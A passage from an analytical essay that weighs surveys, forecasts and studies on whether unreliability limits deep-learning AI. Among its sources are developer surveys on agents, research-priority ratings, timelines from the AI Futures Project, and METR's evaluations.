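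The developers dealt with unreliability mainly by limiting what their agents do. Of the deployed agents, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, which gives small errors fewer chances to add up. In the survey, 74% relied primarily on people to evaluate the agents' work, and 52% of the agents served mainly the company's own employees. Interviewees said they often released agents internally first because mistakes there do less harm and staff are on hand to catch them.

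Most users accepted slow agents. Two-thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, which leaves time for checks and repeated attempts. Interviewees said that agents this slow could still be ten times faster than the people who previously did the work. Some teams kept older models running because a newer one could break prompts and workflows built around the old one's behaviour. A more capable model could therefore make their system less reliable, at least until they had rebuilt it.

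These results support the claims that reliability matters most to developers and that engineers can work around unreliability. The study doesn't show how well the workarounds succeed, because Pan and colleagues relied on what developers told them and left direct audits of the agents to follow-up work.

The sample of 86 also leaves out companies that dropped their agents because of constant mistakes, so the survey may understate how often unreliability stops a project. The respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' professional networks, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Because every question was optional, some results rest on only 50 to 70 answers. With 53 answers, chance could move a figure of 66% by about 13 percentage points either way. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice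 is.

Users seem to have the same worry. In Anthropic's study of more than 80,000 people, unreliability was the concern they cited most often. Commercial interest is unlikely to explain this result, because it is unflattering to a company that sells AI. The study is good evidence of what bothers people who use AI, but most users have no special knowledge of how quickly errors will become rarer. They may also mention unreliability because they encounter it every day, while other problems are less visible.

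### A survey of research priorities

For *Expert Survey*, which has "AI reliability and security" in its subtitle, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate the importance and tractability of areas of technical research, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. An area counted as important if solving its main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage, and as tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. The survey did not ask whether reliability is a hard barrier for deep learning.

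Nine people rated oversight and monitoring of language-model agents, which scored 4.67 out of 5 for importance and 4.22 for tractability. These scores suggest that some specialists think developers could do much more to catch agents' mistakes and misbehaviour at modest cost. They don't measure whether unreliability is holding deep learning back, because the importance scale starts at 100 deaths. An agent that gets one invoice in 20 wrong is unreliable but would hardly register on that scale.

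The rankings are also fragile. The top area, which studies how abilities emerge as models grow, received a perfect 5 for importance from only three people. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly by inviting researchers who had written important papers in each area, and asked them to rate only the areas they knew, so many respondents were judging the importance of their own work.

### Forecasts of human-level AI

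In 2016, 352 machine-learning researchers gave a combined 50% chance that within 45 years, or by about 2061, machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In a 2023 survey, the median date for a 50% chance was 2047, about 14 years earlier, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

These dates reflect reliability only indirectly. A machine that often fails can't do every task better than a person, so a respondent who expects high reliability to take decades should give a late date. But a late date could equally reflect doubts about robots or scientific creativity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that answers change substantially with the wording, for example when the question is about "full automation", and that optimists about the field may be more likely to take part. Its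 most serious concern is that experts have no track record of predicting this kind of AI, so nobody can tell whose forecasts to trust.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, makes much bolder forecasts. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They now gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

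If these forecasts are right, unreliability will delay AI research only briefly, if at all. But research can tolerate more failures than flying an aircraft can. A laboratory can run a hundred experiments, discard the 90 that fail and still move faster than before, as long as it can recognise the ten that worked. AI could therefore speed up research while still making too many mistakes to run a hospital ward alone. The second forecast is harder to reconcile with a lasting barrier, because AI that beat top experts at virtually all tasks would have to do so in many jobs where a single mistake is unacceptable.

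The update's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. Outsiders can't easily check such estimates. Newsroom America mentions a METR study from the same month suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, but the published version was heavily redacted. Faster research also doesn't guarantee that error rates will fall in every kind of work. The researchers would need to choose reliability as a goal and have ways to measure it where no program can score the answer.

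### Kapoor's reaction to METR's update

Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on the Princeton study, was more cautious later that month. METR had just reported fast progress on checkable tasks, but its staff had found none of the models' test designs useful. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative tasks, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended ones, and said a fuller understanding would need much more work.

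Given his earlier work, Kapoor's lack of surprise is expected and adds little evidence. METR's results support him on the current gap between checkable and open-ended work, but they also show signs of progress. METR rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on test design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, so neither Kapoor nor the forecasters can expect a quick answer from the data.

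### Facts, definitions or uses?

These assessments are hard to add together because the people in them were judging different things.

| Assessment | When | What people judged |
|---|---|---|
| Cremer's interviews | 2019–2020 | What deep learning lacks compared with an average adult |
| AAAI survey | By early 2025 | Whether current approaches will scale to general AI, and whether factuality and trustworthiness will soon be solved |
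| O'Brien and colleagues | December 2024 – March 2025 | Which research would most reduce severe harm |
| Pan and colleagues | April – November 2025 | What makes agents hard to build |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | When AI will replace the best AI researchers |

Experts disagree partly because they define reliability differently. In the AAAI survey, 59% agreed that trustworthiness as currently formulated is ill-defined, and about 60% thought it would not be solved soon. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% held both views. Someone who takes "reliable" to mean free of error can call the problem unsolved while someone who takes it to mean better than the average worker calls it solved.

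A larger part of the disagreement is about which uses matter. Developers in Pan's survey accepted having people check the work, and by that standard many agents were already good enough. The AAAI panel was considering critical applications, where it says a lack of trustworthiness has always been an obstacle. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project focus on AI research because they expect progress there to speed up everything else. All three could be right about the uses they care about.

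One disagreement is about facts rather than definitions. The forecasters expect rapid progress to reach nearly all expert work within a few years, while Kapoor and his colleagues do not think agents based on language models are on track for 99.9% to 99.999% reliability. They can't both be right if nearly all expert work includes jobs that need such reliability. Measuring how often successive models fail at the same open-ended jobs would help to settle this.

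Experts on both sides have incentives to hold their views. O'Brien and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in 2024, "We are rapidly running out of truly convincing blockers". Amodei has a reason to think so because he needs to raise billions of dollars. Most of the AAAI respondents worked in universities, and academics have a smaller incentive to see problems as unsolved, since such problems attract grants. The AI Futures Project is known for its short timelines, which may make it slower to accept evidence for long ones. These incentives don't make any of the views wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to measured failure rates than to general impressions.

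An assessment's age matters even more. The best models' time horizons were about an hour when AAAI published its survey in early 2025, and have since passed a day. Many of the respondents may have changed their minds since, and nobody knows in which direction. The most recent forecasts avoid this problem, but they come from a small group with similar views, so they can't replace a new survey of the whole field.

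A better survey would name a job and a failure rate. For example, researchers could ask in which year an agent will handle 1,000 insurance claims without anyone checking its work and make at most one serious mistake, and what it will cost per claim. They could ask the same about a task with no clear right answer, such as planning a company's research. People who expect an error floor would answer "never" to at least one of these questions, and those who expect a delay would give a date that others could later check.
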